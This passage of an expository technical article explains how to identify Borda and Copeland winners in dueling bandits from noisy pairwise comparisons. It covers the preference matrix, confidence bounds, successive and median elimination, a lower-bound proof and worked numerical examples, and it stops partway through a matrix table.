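# Finding Borda and Copeland Winners from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons: How Many Comparisons It Takes and What That Means for Learning from Human Preferences

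## What does "best" mean when all one has is noisy comparisons?

In the dueling bandits problem in machine learning, a learner (usually a program) must pick the best of several options by comparing them two at a time. Each comparison, or duel, returns only the winner, and the outcome is noisy, so the better option sometimes loses. The learner chooses which pair to compare next and can repeat pairs. Because each duel takes time or money, the learner aims to reach a reliable answer with few duels. The name comes from the older multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and each pull of an arm gives a numerical payout. The options in dueling bandits are still called "arms", although a duel gives no numerical payout.

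The problem comes from search engines. An operator with several candidate ranking methods wants to know which one serves users best. Hired judges can grade documents for relevance, but their grades are expensive and don't reflect who is searching or why. Clicks cost little to collect, but people tend to click on results near the top of the page. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) builds on a technique that avoids both difficulties by mixing the results of two methods on one page and recording which method's results attract more clicks. This shows fairly reliably which method did better, but doesn't give either one a score. In that paper, the learner searches a continuous space of ranking methods. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) set out the version with a finite list of options,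 where Borda and Copeland winners arise.

Developers of language models now collect the same kind of data. A person picks the better of two answers, and the developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs, to many such choices.

### Why ask for comparisons and not grades

People don't grade on a common scale. One judge's 4 is another judge's 3, so averaging their grades mixes the quality of the thing with the judges' habits. Yue and colleagues gave the taste of food as an example of something with no natural scale. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) similarly open *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* by saying that trustworthy absolute feedback can be hard to get, expensive or biased, and that relative judgments are often easier to elicit.

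A controlled test supports this, with some qualifications. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing pairs and by grading each painting from 1 to 5. Five experts judged each of three categories, using the same paintings and aesthetic criteria for both methods. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for grades. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and criterion. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as grades, but the advantage remained in a control that equalized the number of judgments. Some of it may still come from the coarseness of the five-point scale, which forces many ties among the fifty paintings in each category.

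Comparisons produce an order without a scale, so they cannot show whether the best painting is any good. Zhao and colleagues used the grades to set the scale. The number of pairs also grows quickly, since n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty paintings make 1,225, and the experts judged only half of them because the full set would have cost too much. Because the comparisons are noisy, one duel per pair is rarely enough.

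### The preference matrix

With the options numbered from 1 to n, p_ij is the probability that option i wins a duel against option j. One of the two must win, so p_ij + p_ji = 1. The preference matrix is the table of these probabilities. The learner does not know the matrix and can only sample from it.

One can learn the matrix by repeating duels, assuming that the probabilities stay fixed over time and each outcome is independent of all earlier ones. With human judges, asking one person the same question repeatedly would not give independent outcomes, so the natural reading is that each duel goes to a new person picked at random. Then p_ij is the share of the population that prefers i to j.

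Option i "beats" option j when p_ij is above 1/2. This is a property of the matrix, so i can beat j and still lose a particular duel to it by chance. The smaller the pairwise gap, |p_ij − 1/2|, the harder it is to find out which option beats the other.

Suppose someone handed over the whole matrix, so that there was nothing left to estimate. It might still be unclear which option is best.

### When no option beats all the others

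The obvious candidate is an option that beats every other one, called the Condorcet winner after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied elections. There can be at most one, and there may be none. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021), gives an example in which option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 1, each with probability 0.6, so none of the three beats both of the others.

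Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of the population ranks the options 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another third ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the last third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1.

If no pair is exactly even, only a cycle can rule out a Condorcet winner. Any option that is not the Condorcet winner loses to some other option. Moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it therefore either ends at a Condorcet winner or returns to an earlier option, which completes a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives this result for the responses of a language model and notes that the converse fails. A Condorcet winner can exist even when other options form a cycle. Bengs and colleagues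 give a matrix in which option 1 beats each of the other three, and those three form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9.

Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, found no Condorcet winner in one of the web-search datasets they used. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, report that such cases arise regularly in search data, and that in realistic settings a Condorcet winner quickly becomes less likely as the number of options grows. They also warn that a method that assumes a Condorcet winner may keep comparing for a very long time and never reach a decision, which is a serious defect when each comparison is an experiment on live users.

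### Borda and Copeland winners

Two other definitions always give an answer. The Borda score of option i is its average chance of winning over all the opponents:

s_i = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{j ≠ i} p_ij

The Borda score of option i is the probability that i beats an opponent picked uniformly at random from the other options, so one can estimate it by repeatedly comparing i with opponents picked this way. The Borda winner is the option with the highest Borda score, and the Borda gap of any other option is the winner's score minus its own.

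The Copeland score of option i is the number of opponents j that it beats, meaning p_ij > 1/2. A Copeland winner is an option with the highest score.

Any finite list of scores has a maximum, so every preference matrix has both kinds of winner, but they need not be unique. In the three-option cycle, every option has Borda score 0.5 and Copeland score 1, so both rules produce a three-way tie. This seems right, since nothing in the matrix distinguishes the options. Ties are more common for Copeland scores, because these are whole numbers between 0 and n − 1. Jamieson and colleagues assume that the Borda winner is unique.

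The Copeland rule extends Condorcet's. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, beats all n − 1 opponents and so is the only Copeland winner. A four-option matrix in the conference slides for *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Katariya, Jamieson and colleagues, 2015) shows that the Borda winner can be a different option. Each row gives one option's chances of beating each of the others, and the option's Copeland score is the number of entries in its row above 1/2.

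| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 0.49 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Option 4 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.40 | – | 0.30 | 0 |

Option 1 beats every other option, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only Copeland winner. Option 2 is the Borda winner, with a score of (0.49 + 0.99 + 0.99)/3 = 0.82 against 0.51 for option 1. The pairwise preferences contain no cycle and rank the options 1, 2, 3, 4. The two rules still disagree because a Copeland score adds one point for any win, whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99, while a Borda score averages the probabilities.

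One can argue for either option. A slim majority would choose option 1 over option 2. But option 1 has close to an even chance against every other option, including option 4, which nearly everyone ranks below option 2. In a similar example with t-shirt designs, Jamieson and colleagues think the Borda winner should clearly get the prize, but the case is less clear than that because their preferred design would lose a straight vote against its rival. The choice of rule has to come before the choice of method. As Saad and colleagues note, guarantees about finding the Borda winner do not carry over to the Condorcet winner, because the two can be different options.

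The three definitions agree under stronger assumptions. In the Bradley–Terry model, each option has a single number for its strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the odds of a duel, so the strongest option wins under all three.

### What counts as success

Noisy duels can mislead the learner no matter how many it runs, so no method can guarantee the right answer every time. The strict goal therefore allows a failure probability δ, say 0.05. The learner chooses its duels, decides when to stop, and names one option. The method meets the goal if that option is the true winner with probability at least 1 − δ for every preference matrix in the class it is meant for. Its sample complexity is the number of duels it runs before stopping.

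The number of comparisons an algorithm makes is random, and papers bound it in different ways. Some bound its average, while others give a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ and does not cover the remaining runs. Saad and colleagues show that for Condorcet winners the two kinds of bound can differ by a factor as large as the number of options.

The strict goal is hard to meet when options are nearly tied. If two options are almost even, it takes an enormous number of duels to show which is better, and if they are exactly even, no finite number is enough. The relaxed goal requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the named option be within a tolerance ε of the best, where ε = 0 gives the strict goal. This kind of guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", with δ corresponding to "probably" and ε to "approximately".

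For Borda winners, the tolerance naturally means a Borda score at most ε below the highest. It is harder to define for Copeland winners, because an option earns a full point for an opponent it beats with probability 0.501 and nothing for one it beats with probability 0.499. A tiny change in the matrix can therefore change the score by a full point, so authors have to decide what counts as nearly winning. Bengs and colleagues remark that approximation errors are harder to define for comparisons than for numerical rewards.

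Much of the literature, including the two papers of 2009, aims instead for low regret. The learner runs for T rounds and incurs a penalty in each round for using inferior options. When there is a Condorcet winner w, the usual penalty for a duel between i and j is the average of p_wi − 1/2 and p_wj − 1/2. This penalty is zero only if the learner duels w against itself, which yields no information and amounts to a final commitment to w. In search, Yue and Joachims interpret regret as the fraction of users who would have preferred the best ranking method to the ones they got.

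Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in an earlier version of the same survey, note that the regret of a duel depends on which options take part, while sample complexity counts every duel equally. In the four-option matrix, a duel between options 3 and 4 adds 1 to the sample complexity. Its regret is 0.01 by the definition above, since option 1 barely beats either of them. Zoghi and colleagues instead define regret as twice the winner's Copeland score minus the scores of the two options in the duel, with each score first divided by n − 1. By that definition, the same duel has regret 2 − 1/3 − 0, or about 1.67.

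A method for the strict goal easily gives a regret bound if we set δ = 1/T, find the winner, and duel it against itself for the rest of the T rounds. The winner is wrong with probability at most 1/T, and a wrong winner adds at most about T to the regret, so errors add at most a constant on average. However, Yue and colleagues observe that the most efficient known methods for finding a maximum with few noisy comparisons do badly on regret, because they use too many comparisons on options far from the best.

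The appropriate goal depends on who bears the burden of the comparisons. When real users see the results, a poor ranking hurts them, so regret is the sensible measure. A company that pays annotators by the label pays as much to compare two bad answers as two good ones, so it should care about the number of duels.

### How many duels it takes to tell two options apart

Nearly every bound on that number rests on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Take t independent observations, each between 0 and 1, with the same mean μ. For any c > 0, the probability that their average exceeds μ by c or more is at most

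exp(−2tc²)

and the same bound holds for falling short of μ by c or more. The chance of a deviation in either direction is then at most 2·exp(−2tc²).

Apply this to a single pair with p_ij = 1/2 + Δ. Run t duels and declare that the option with more wins beats the other. The declaration can be wrong only if the observed share of wins for i is 1/2 or less, which is at least Δ below its mean. By Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most exp(−2tΔ²). To push it down to δ, it is enough to take

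t ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²)

Comparing two scores works in almost the same way. Suppose two options have mean scores that differ by Δ, and each is observed t times. Their averages can be in the wrong order only if the average for the option with the higher mean is at least Δ/2 too low or the other average is at least Δ/2 too high. Each has probability at most exp(−tΔ²/2), so the probability of a wrong order is at most δ once t ≥ 2·ln(2/δ)/Δ².

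The constants differ, but both counts grow like log(1/δ)/Δ². The random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Cutting the chance of error from 5% to 0.5% raises that number by only about 77%. With a tolerance of ε, differences smaller than ε no longer need to be settled, so the number of comparisons for any one decision stops growing at about log(1/δ)/ε².

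These formulas require Δ, which the learner does not know in advance. The standard remedy is to compute a confidence interval around the observed share of wins and stop once it no longer contains 1/2. Yue and colleagues use an interval of half-width √(log(1/δ)/t) after t duels and show that a match then ends after a number of duels proportional to 1/Δ², times a logarithm. Checking after every duel creates more opportunities for error, so the interval has to be a little wider than for a single check. Jamieson and colleagues put t² inside the logarithm, which keeps the total risk of error over all checks below δ and adds little to the number of duels.

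With δ = 0.05, the rule for a single pair requires 7 duels to establish that option 2 beats option 3 in the four-option matrix, 150 for option 3 against option 4, and about 15,000 for each of the three pairs with option 1. A learner that knew the gaps but not which options they belonged to would need about 72,000 duels to settle all six pairs with a total error of 5% and name the Copeland winner. Almost all of those duels would be spent on option 1's near ties. The top two Borda scores are 0.31 apart, so about 90 duels per option against random opponents, 360 in all, would be enough to name the Borda winner with the same confidence.

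A cleverer method could skip some pairs, but not the duel between options 1 and 2. If p_12 were 0.49 instead of 0.51, option 2 would beat all three opponents and become the Copeland winner, while its Borda score would only move from 0.82 to 0.83. This matrix makes the Borda winner easier to find, but other matrices do the opposite. For example, suppose there are three options with p_12 = 0.6, p_13 = 0.8 and p_23 = 0.99. Every pairwise gap is at least 0.1, so the Copeland winner, option 1, is easy to find. But the top two Borda scores are 0.700 and 0.695, and separating them takes tens of thousands of duels or more for each of the two options.

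## How does comparing each option with a random opponent find the Borda winner?

Duels against random opponents are enough to estimate an option's Borda score, so finding the Borda winner amounts to finding the slot machine with the highest average payout. Statisticians had good methods for this problem long before anyone wrote about dueling bandits.

The score comes from elections. Under Borda's rule, each voter ranks all n candidates and gives n − 1 points to the first, n − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014) point out in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* that a candidate's total is also the number of comparisons it wins across all voters and rivals. Dividing candidate i's average points per voter by n − 1 gives s_i.

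### The Borda reduction

Let J be an opponent drawn uniformly from the n − 1 options other than i. Then

P(i beats J) = Σ_{j ≠ i} P(J = j) · p_ij = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{j ≠ i} p_ij = s_i

So option i beats J with probability s_i. If the learner draws a new opponent for each duel, the results are independent, and it can treat option i as a slot machine that returns 1 with probability s_i and 0 otherwise. Any method that finds the best slot machine will therefore find the Borda winner with the same guarantee, using one duel per pull.

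Katariya and colleagues named this step the Borda reduction in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*. They credit the observation to earlier work, including *Generic Exploration and K-armed Voting Bandits* (2013), in which Urvoy, Clerot and colleagues wanted one exploration method for several definitions of "best" when the answers come from a crowd with mixed tastes.

### Measuring every score

The simplest method gives each option the same number of duels against random opponents and names the option with the highest share of wins. To have all n shares within c of the true scores with probability at least 1 − δ, allow each a failure probability of δ/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, this requires

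t ≥ ln(2n/δ) / (2c²)

For the four-option matrix, with δ = 0.05 and c = 0.15, this comes to 113 duels per option, or 452 in all. The top two scores are 0.823 for option 2 and 0.51 for option 1. If every estimate is within 0.15 of the true score, option 2's estimate is at least 0.673 and option 1's is at most 0.66, so option 2 has the highest estimate. Finding the winner alone takes only about 90 duels per option. The extra duels are needed to estimate every score to within 0.15.

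In *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues use the same calculation to rank all the options. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the true score, the resulting order never places an option above another whose score is more than ε higher. This takes (2n/ε²)·ln(2n/δ) duels in total. In the example, ε is 0.3, which guarantees the correct first place but allows any order among the other three, because their scores differ by at most 0.21.

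One can also save about half of the duels by counting each one as an observation for both options. Lee and colleagues draw a pair of options and a participant at random, ask the participant which option is better, and add a point to the winner. This works because each option's opponents are still uniformly random. The total number of comparisons needed doesn't depend on how many people take part.

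Lee and colleagues applied this to a reform of Finland's off-road traffic law, in which 308 people evaluated ideas on 41 topics, with 2 to 15 ideas per topic. Extrapolating from those topics, they estimate that with 100 ideas and 1,000 participants, each participant would need to make 19 comparisons for an error of 0.05 and 8 for an error of 0.1. The number of comparisons grew as the theory predicts in the data, but 100 ideas is far more than the 15 in the largest topic.

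### Successive elimination

The figure of 452 duels depended on knowing in advance that the top two scores were more than 0.3 apart. A real learner doesn't have this information, so it can't choose c. Equal sampling also uses as many duels on option 4, a clearly bad option, as on each of the two contenders.

Successive elimination deals with both problems. The idea goes back to a 1964 statistics paper. Katariya and colleagues adapt it to duels, and so does *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016). A simple version works as follows.

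1. In round t, every option still in play duels one opponent, drawn uniformly from all the other options, including those already out.
2. The learner updates each remaining option's share of wins and puts an interval around it, extending c_t = √(ln(4nt²/δ)/(2t)) in each direction.
3. The learner discards any option whose interval lies entirely below the leader's, meaning that its share of wins is more than 2c_t lower.
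4. When only one option remains, the learner stops and names it.

The proof again uses Hoeffding's inequality, which shows that a given option's interval in round t misses its true score with probability at most δ/(2nt²). Over all n options and all rounds, these probabilities add up to at most (δ/2)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.82δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its option's true score in every round.

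Suppose that no option's share of wins differs from its Borda score by more than c_t. Write b for the Borda winner and Δ_i = s_b − s_i for the Borda gap of option i. The winner's share then never falls more than 2c_t behind a rival's, so the learner never discards the winner. Option i's share trails the winner's by at least Δ_i − 2c_t. Once 4c_t is less than Δ_i, this difference exceeds 2c_t and the learner discards option i, which happens after roughly (8/Δ_i²)·ln(4nt²/δ) rounds.

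In the four-option matrix with δ = 0.05, if the shares of wins stay close to the true scores, the method discards option 4 around round 111, option 3 around round 152 and option 1 around round 357. That takes a little under 1,000 duels, but the proven limit is about 4,600. Both numbers are well above 452 because the learner has to discover the gap and allow for errors in every round. Discarding options early saves few duels when there are only four options.

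The intervals are also wider than they need to be. Heckel and colleagues use a similar formula with larger constants, and in their simulations much narrower intervals required fewer duels and still kept the error rate below δ.

### How many duels this takes

The number of duels for this version is of the order of Σ_{i ≠ b} (1/Δ_i²)·log(n/(δΔ_i²)). More refined methods for slot machines reduce the logarithm. Through the reduction, Katariya and colleagues obtain a bound of order

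Σ_{i ≠ b} (1/Δ_i²) · log( log(1/Δ_i²) / δ )

The inner logarithm comes from checking the results after every round, and it is small. For a Borda gap of 0.01, ln(1/Δ²) is about 9.2, and its logarithm is about 2.2. The bound for Heckel and colleagues' algorithm multiplies 1/Δ_i² by log(n/δ) and log(2·log(2/Δ_i)). The same algorithm can also find the top k options or the full ranking.

Each bound depends mainly on the sum of 1/Δ_i² over the inferior options, so the options closest to the winner add the most. In the four-option matrix, the terms are 10.2 for option 1, 4.8 for option 3 and 3.7 for option 4, so option 1, the runner-up, contributes more than half of the sum. If all the gaps stay above some fixed size as the list grows, the number of duels grows roughly in proportion to n, while the number of pairs grows like n².

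Equal sampling has to give every option as many duels as it takes to distinguish the closest rival from the winner. Heckel and colleagues find that when scores are evenly spaced, about 1/n apart, elimination needs on the order of n² duels and a fixed design needs n³, ignoring logarithms. If all the inferior options have the same score, elimination saves almost no duels.

The reduction ignores some information about how the scores constrain each other. Since every duel has exactly one winner, the scores always add up to n/2, and some combinations can't occur. For example, Heckel and colleagues note that four options can't have scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, because the first two can't both be certain to beat each other. But without further assumptions about the matrix, no method can improve on one built for slot machines by more than logarithmic factors.

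### When nearly the best is good enough

Small Borda gaps can arise even when the best option is easy to recognise. Falahatgar and colleagues simulated a matrix in which each option beats every later one with probability 0.6. With 100 options, option 2 beats every option except option 1, so the Borda scores of options 1 and 2 are 0.600 and 0.598, and 1/Δ² is about 245,000. As the number of options grew, the algorithm of Heckel and colleagues did worse than methods that compare contenders directly. Direct comparison is easier here because the pairwise gap is 0.1, but those methods rely on the options having a consistent order.

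If a score of 0.598 is good enough, we can look instead for any option whose score is within ε of the best. Plain sampling does this with (2/ε²)·ln(n/δ) duels per option, or (2n/ε²)·ln(n/δ) in total, which no longer depends on the gaps. The logarithm contains n because we guard against a misleading result for each option separately.

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, removed the n from the logarithm, which reduced the total to the order of (n/ε²)·log(1/δ). Their method, median elimination, samples all the remaining options equally in each round and discards the half with the lower averages. The first round allows a loss of ε/4 in the best remaining score, with failure probability δ/2. Each later round allows three quarters of the previous loss and half the previous failure probability.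 The losses therefore add up to at most ε and the failure probabilities to at most δ.

Eliminating half the options each round makes individual errors less dangerous. A single bad option that gets lucky can't eliminate the best one, because about half the options would have to score higher than the best one in the same round. The number of duels per option in the first round therefore doesn't have to grow with n. Each later round has half as many options as the one before, and each option needs about 16/9 as many duels because the tolerance is tighter. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, each round then uses 8/9 as many duels as the one before, so the total stays proportional to n.

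Falahatgar and colleagues combine this result with the Borda reduction and conclude that, for any preference matrix, on the order of (n/ε²)·log(1/δ) duels are enough to find an option within ε of the highest Borda score.

The constant left out of the order of growth is very large, partly because powers of 8/9 shrink slowly. Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*, calculate that with 100 options median elimination needs more than 1,000 times (n/ε²)·log(1/δ) samples. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is about 120 million duels, while plain sampling needs about 608,000. They find that plain sampling needs fewer samples whenever there are fewer than 2^1500 options, which includes every practical case.

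Hassidim and colleagues' own method discards options far more aggressively. After the first round it keeps only a fraction slightly larger than δ, so the later rounds add few comparisons. In its most refined form, the total approaches (n/(2ε²))·log(1/δ) comparisons as n grows, provided that δ is at least 1/n, which is the number needed to estimate each option's score separately to within ε. But they switch to plain sampling when there are fewer than 100,000 options. For a list that people will judge, the choice is therefore between plain sampling and successive elimination, and it depends on whether one expects many options to be clearly bad.

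### What the reduction does not need

These guarantees hold even when the options have no consistent order and there is no Condorcet winner. Lee and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and three candidates, in which 52 voters prefer A to B, 64 prefer B to C and 55 prefer C to A. This is a cycle, so no candidate beats both others. The Borda scores are 0.485 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.455 for C, and duels against random opponents will still find B.

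Methods that assume more structure can fail badly when the assumption is slightly wrong. Heckel and colleagues started with ten options that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and replaced a growing fraction of the matrix entries with random numbers. Their elimination method kept its accuracy throughout. One rival built for the Bradley–Terry model and another that relies on transitivity made many more errors and needed many more duels. Heckel and colleagues note that neither rival was designed for such matrices, but a survey designer rarely knows beforehand whether the model holds.

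The learner also doesn't need to know the individual entries p_ij. The 452 duels in the four-option example amount to about 75 per pair, whereas it takes about 15,000 to establish that option 1 beats option 2. The learner correctly identifies option 2 as the Borda winner without finding out whether it or option 1 would win a majority vote between them. A learner who wants Copeland scores can also use random opponents, but must repeat the duel with each one until it is clear which option usually wins.

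### What the reduction does need

Each opponent must be equally likely to be drawn. If option i meets opponent j with probability q_j, its share of wins approaches Σ q_j·p_ij, which equals the Borda score only by coincidence when the q_j are unequal. For example, if option 2 meets option 1 in 80% of its duels and options 3 and 4 in 10% each, its share of wins approaches 0.59 instead of its Borda score of 0.823, regardless of the number of duels.

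Successive elimination can lead to this mistake if the learner avoids spending duels on discarded options by drawing opponents only from those still in play. In the four-option matrix, options 1 and 2 would soon be the only ones left and could only duel each other. Option 1 wins 51% of those duels, so given enough time the learner would discard option 2, the Borda winner, and name option 1. For the same reason, elimination can't be combined with counting each duel for both sides, because the duels counted for a randomly drawn opponent would all be against options still in play.

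If the probabilities q_j are known and none is zero, reweighting removes the bias. The learner counts a win against j as 1/((n − 1)·q_j) in place of 1, and the expected value of a duel becomes

Σ_{j ≠ i} q_j · p_ij / ((n − 1)·q_j) = s_i

In the example, a win against option 1 counts as 0.42 and a win against option 3 or 4 as 3.33, and the average is again 0.823. The correction makes the estimate noisier because a few rare duels now get most of the weight. The variance here is about eleven times that of uniform sampling, so the same precision takes about eleven times as many duels. When each opponent has appeared often enough, it is better to compute the share of wins against each one and take the plain average of the shares. If some opponent never appears, no weighting can recover the probability of beating it.

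Katariya and colleagues use two corrections of this kind. Their algorithm draws one opponent per round from all n options and has every remaining option duel it. An option drawn as its own opponent gets a loss, which multiplies its average by (n − 1)/n, so they multiply the average by n/(n − 1) to correct it. They also estimate single entries of the matrix from the same duels. Each opponent is drawn in only about one round in n, so they count a win against it n times. After t rounds, this estimate is correct on average but only about as precise as one from t/n ordinary duels.

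The outcomes also have to be fresh and independent. If a single judge with fixed opinions answered all 113 questions about option 2, the share of wins would approach that judge's own Borda score for it, which may be far from the population's. Counting the same stored duel again adds no new information.

### Choosing a whole team

Sometimes the learner must choose a combination of options. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) considers a committee with ℓ positions and a list of candidates, each suited to some of the positions. A matching fills every position with a different candidate, and the learner must find the best one. It can compare two candidates only for the same position, for example by asking a bystander who would make the better treasurer.

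The probability that one matching beats another is defined as the average, over the positions, of the probability that the first matching's candidate beats the second's. A matching's Borda score is its average chance of winning against all possible matchings. The number of matchings can grow exponentially with the number of positions, so estimating each one's score separately would be infeasible.

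The reduction instead works on assignments, each of which places one candidate in one position. An assignment's reward is the probability that its candidate beats whoever holds that position in a uniformly random matching. Because the score of a matching is an average over positions, the rewards of its assignments add up to exactly ℓ times its Borda score. The learner therefore needs to estimate only one number per assignment, and can then compute the best matching with a standard algorithm.

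The opponent should no longer be chosen uniformly from the candidates for the position. Suppose A and B are suited to the first position, and B and C to the second. The three possible matchings, listing the first position first, are A with B, A with C, and B with C. A holds the first position in two of them, so A should be the opponent for that position two thirds of the time.

Nobody knows an efficient way to draw a matching exactly uniformly in general, so Chen and colleagues use an algorithm whose draws deviate from the uniform distribution by at most ε/8 in total. They widen each confidence interval by ε/4 to cover the bias. In each round, the learner computes the matching that looks best so far. It then computes the strongest challenger, using the low end of the confidence interval for each assignment in the leading matching and the high end for all others. If the challenger's total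 reward exceeds the leader's by at most ℓε, the learner stops and returns the leader. Otherwise, it picks the assignment with the widest confidence interval among those on which the two matchings differ, and tests it in a duel against the holder of the same position in a random matching.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the method returns a matching within ε of the highest Borda score. The number of duels is of order H·ln(H/δ), where

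H = Σ_e min( width²/Δ_e², 1/ε² )

The sum runs over all possible assignments e. The gap Δ_e is the least total reward a matching can lose by getting assignment e wrong, either by including e when the best matching doesn't or by omitting it when the best matching does include it. The width measures how many assignments may have to change together to turn one matching into another. To find the exact winner, the learner repeats the procedure, halving ε each time, which adds logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues prove that for some problems the dependence on the gaps is the best possible up to logarithms, but they leave open whether the factor of width² is necessary.

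## Can any method find the Borda winner with fewer comparisons?

Katariya and colleagues proved that a learner with no prior knowledge of the preference matrix gains little by choosing opponents more selectively than the Borda reduction, which picks them at random. A selective learner would look for opponents that separate the leading options and use them more often. For example, if two leading options differ only in how they do against one particular opponent, only duels with that opponent help show which of the two is better.

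### The lower bound

Number the options so that option 1 is the Borda winner. Suppose that there are at least four options, that every p_ij lies between 3/8 and 5/8, and that δ is at most 0.15. Then any method that names the Borda winner with probability at least 1 − δ runs, on average, at least

(1/90) · ln(1/(2δ)) · Σ_{i ≠ 1} 1/(s_1 − s_i)²

duels. The upper bound for the reduction contains the same sum, so the two agree up to a constant and a slowly growing logarithm.

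The constant can matter a lot. For example, a matrix in which each option beats every later one with probability 0.6 meets the conditions. With 100 options and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 10,000 duels, while the proven upper bound for the simple version of successive elimination is more than 200 million. The theorem establishes how the number of duels needed grows as the Borda gaps shrink, but a better-designed method could still save many duels on a given problem.

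### Why clever opponents don't help

The proof compares the true matrix with an altered one with a different winner. A reliable method must give different answers for the two, so it has to run enough duels to tell them apart.

Pick any inferior option i. Raise its chance of beating each opponent other than option 1 by slightly more than

((n − 1)/(n − 2)) · (s_1 − s_i)

and lower those opponents' chances against i to match. This raises n − 2 of the n − 1 entries in option i's row, so its score rises by slightly more than s_1 − s_i and ends just above s_1. Option 1 keeps its old score, and every other option's score falls. Option i is therefore the Borda winner of the altered matrix.

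A reliable method names option 1 with probability at least 1 − δ on the true matrix and at most δ on the altered one. Only duels between i and opponents other than option 1 can help distinguish the matrices, because all other duels have the same probabilities in both.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one such duel helps. If option i wins with probability p and the altered matrix has q instead, the divergence is

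d(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Each outcome of the duel has one probability under p and another under q. The divergence d(p, q) is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second when p is the true probability. It is zero when p and q are equal, and for small differences it grows with the square of the difference. For example, d(0.5, 0.51) is about 0.0002, and d(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.02.

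Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved an inequality that links this quantity to a method's answers. It holds for any rule for choosing pairs and any rule for stopping. Write N_ij for the number of duels between i and j, p′_ij for the altered probabilities, and E for the average on the true matrix. Then

Σ_{j ≠ 1, i} E[N_ij] · d(p_ij, p′_ij) ≥ d(1 − δ, δ)

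The left side is the total evidence the duels provide on average. The right side is the evidence needed to change the method's answer so sharply. For δ up to 0.15, the right side is at least ln(1/(2δ)), which is about 2.3 when δ = 0.05.

It remains to limit the evidence from a single duel. The divergence d(p, q) is never more than (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Since the original entries lie between 3/8 and 5/8, the raised ones stay below 15/16, and the limit is then less than 20(p − q)². Here p − q is the amount of the raise, so the average number of duels that involve option i must satisfy

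E[N_i] ≥ (1/20) · ((n − 2)/(n − 1))² · ln(1/(2δ)) / (s_1 − s_i)²

Summing this over all inferior options counts some duels twice, once for each option in the duel, so we have to halve the total. The constant becomes (1/40) · ((n − 2)/(n − 1))². Its smallest value is 1/90, at n = 4.

The altered matrix changes option i's win probability by the same amount against every opponent, so no single change is much larger than the Borda gap. A learner that compared i with only a few opponents could not rule out that i does slightly better than expected against all the others.

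The altered matrix can have entries as high as 7/8, so the theorem only covers methods that are also reliable outside the range from 3/8 to 5/8. Heckel and colleagues, who extend the bound from finding one winner to ranking, specify that the method must be reliable for every matrix whose entries lie between 1/8 and 7/8. The bound then applies when the method runs on a matrix with entries between 3/8 and 5/8.

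### Two matrices with nearly the same Borda gaps

A learner that knows something about the matrix can find the Borda winner with far fewer comparisons. Katariya and colleagues show this with two matrices, P1 and P2. In both, options 1 and 2 are the top two and beat the rest about three quarters of the time. The number h is fixed, for example at 1/5.

Matrix P1:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against each of 3 to n − 1 | against n | Borda gap |
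|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | – | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 + h | 0 |
| Option 2 | 1/2 | – | 3/4 | 3/4 | h/(n − 1) |
| Options 3 to n − 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | about 1/4 |
| Option n | 1/4 − h | 1/4 | 1/2 | – | about 1/4 |

Matrix P2, with g = h/(n − 1):

| | against 1 | against 2 | against each of 3 to n | Borda gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | – | 1/2 + g | 3/4 + g | 0 |
| Option 2 | 1/2 − g | – | 3/4 | g + g/(n − 1) |
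| Options 3 to n | 1/4 − g | 1/4 | 1/2 | about 1/4 |

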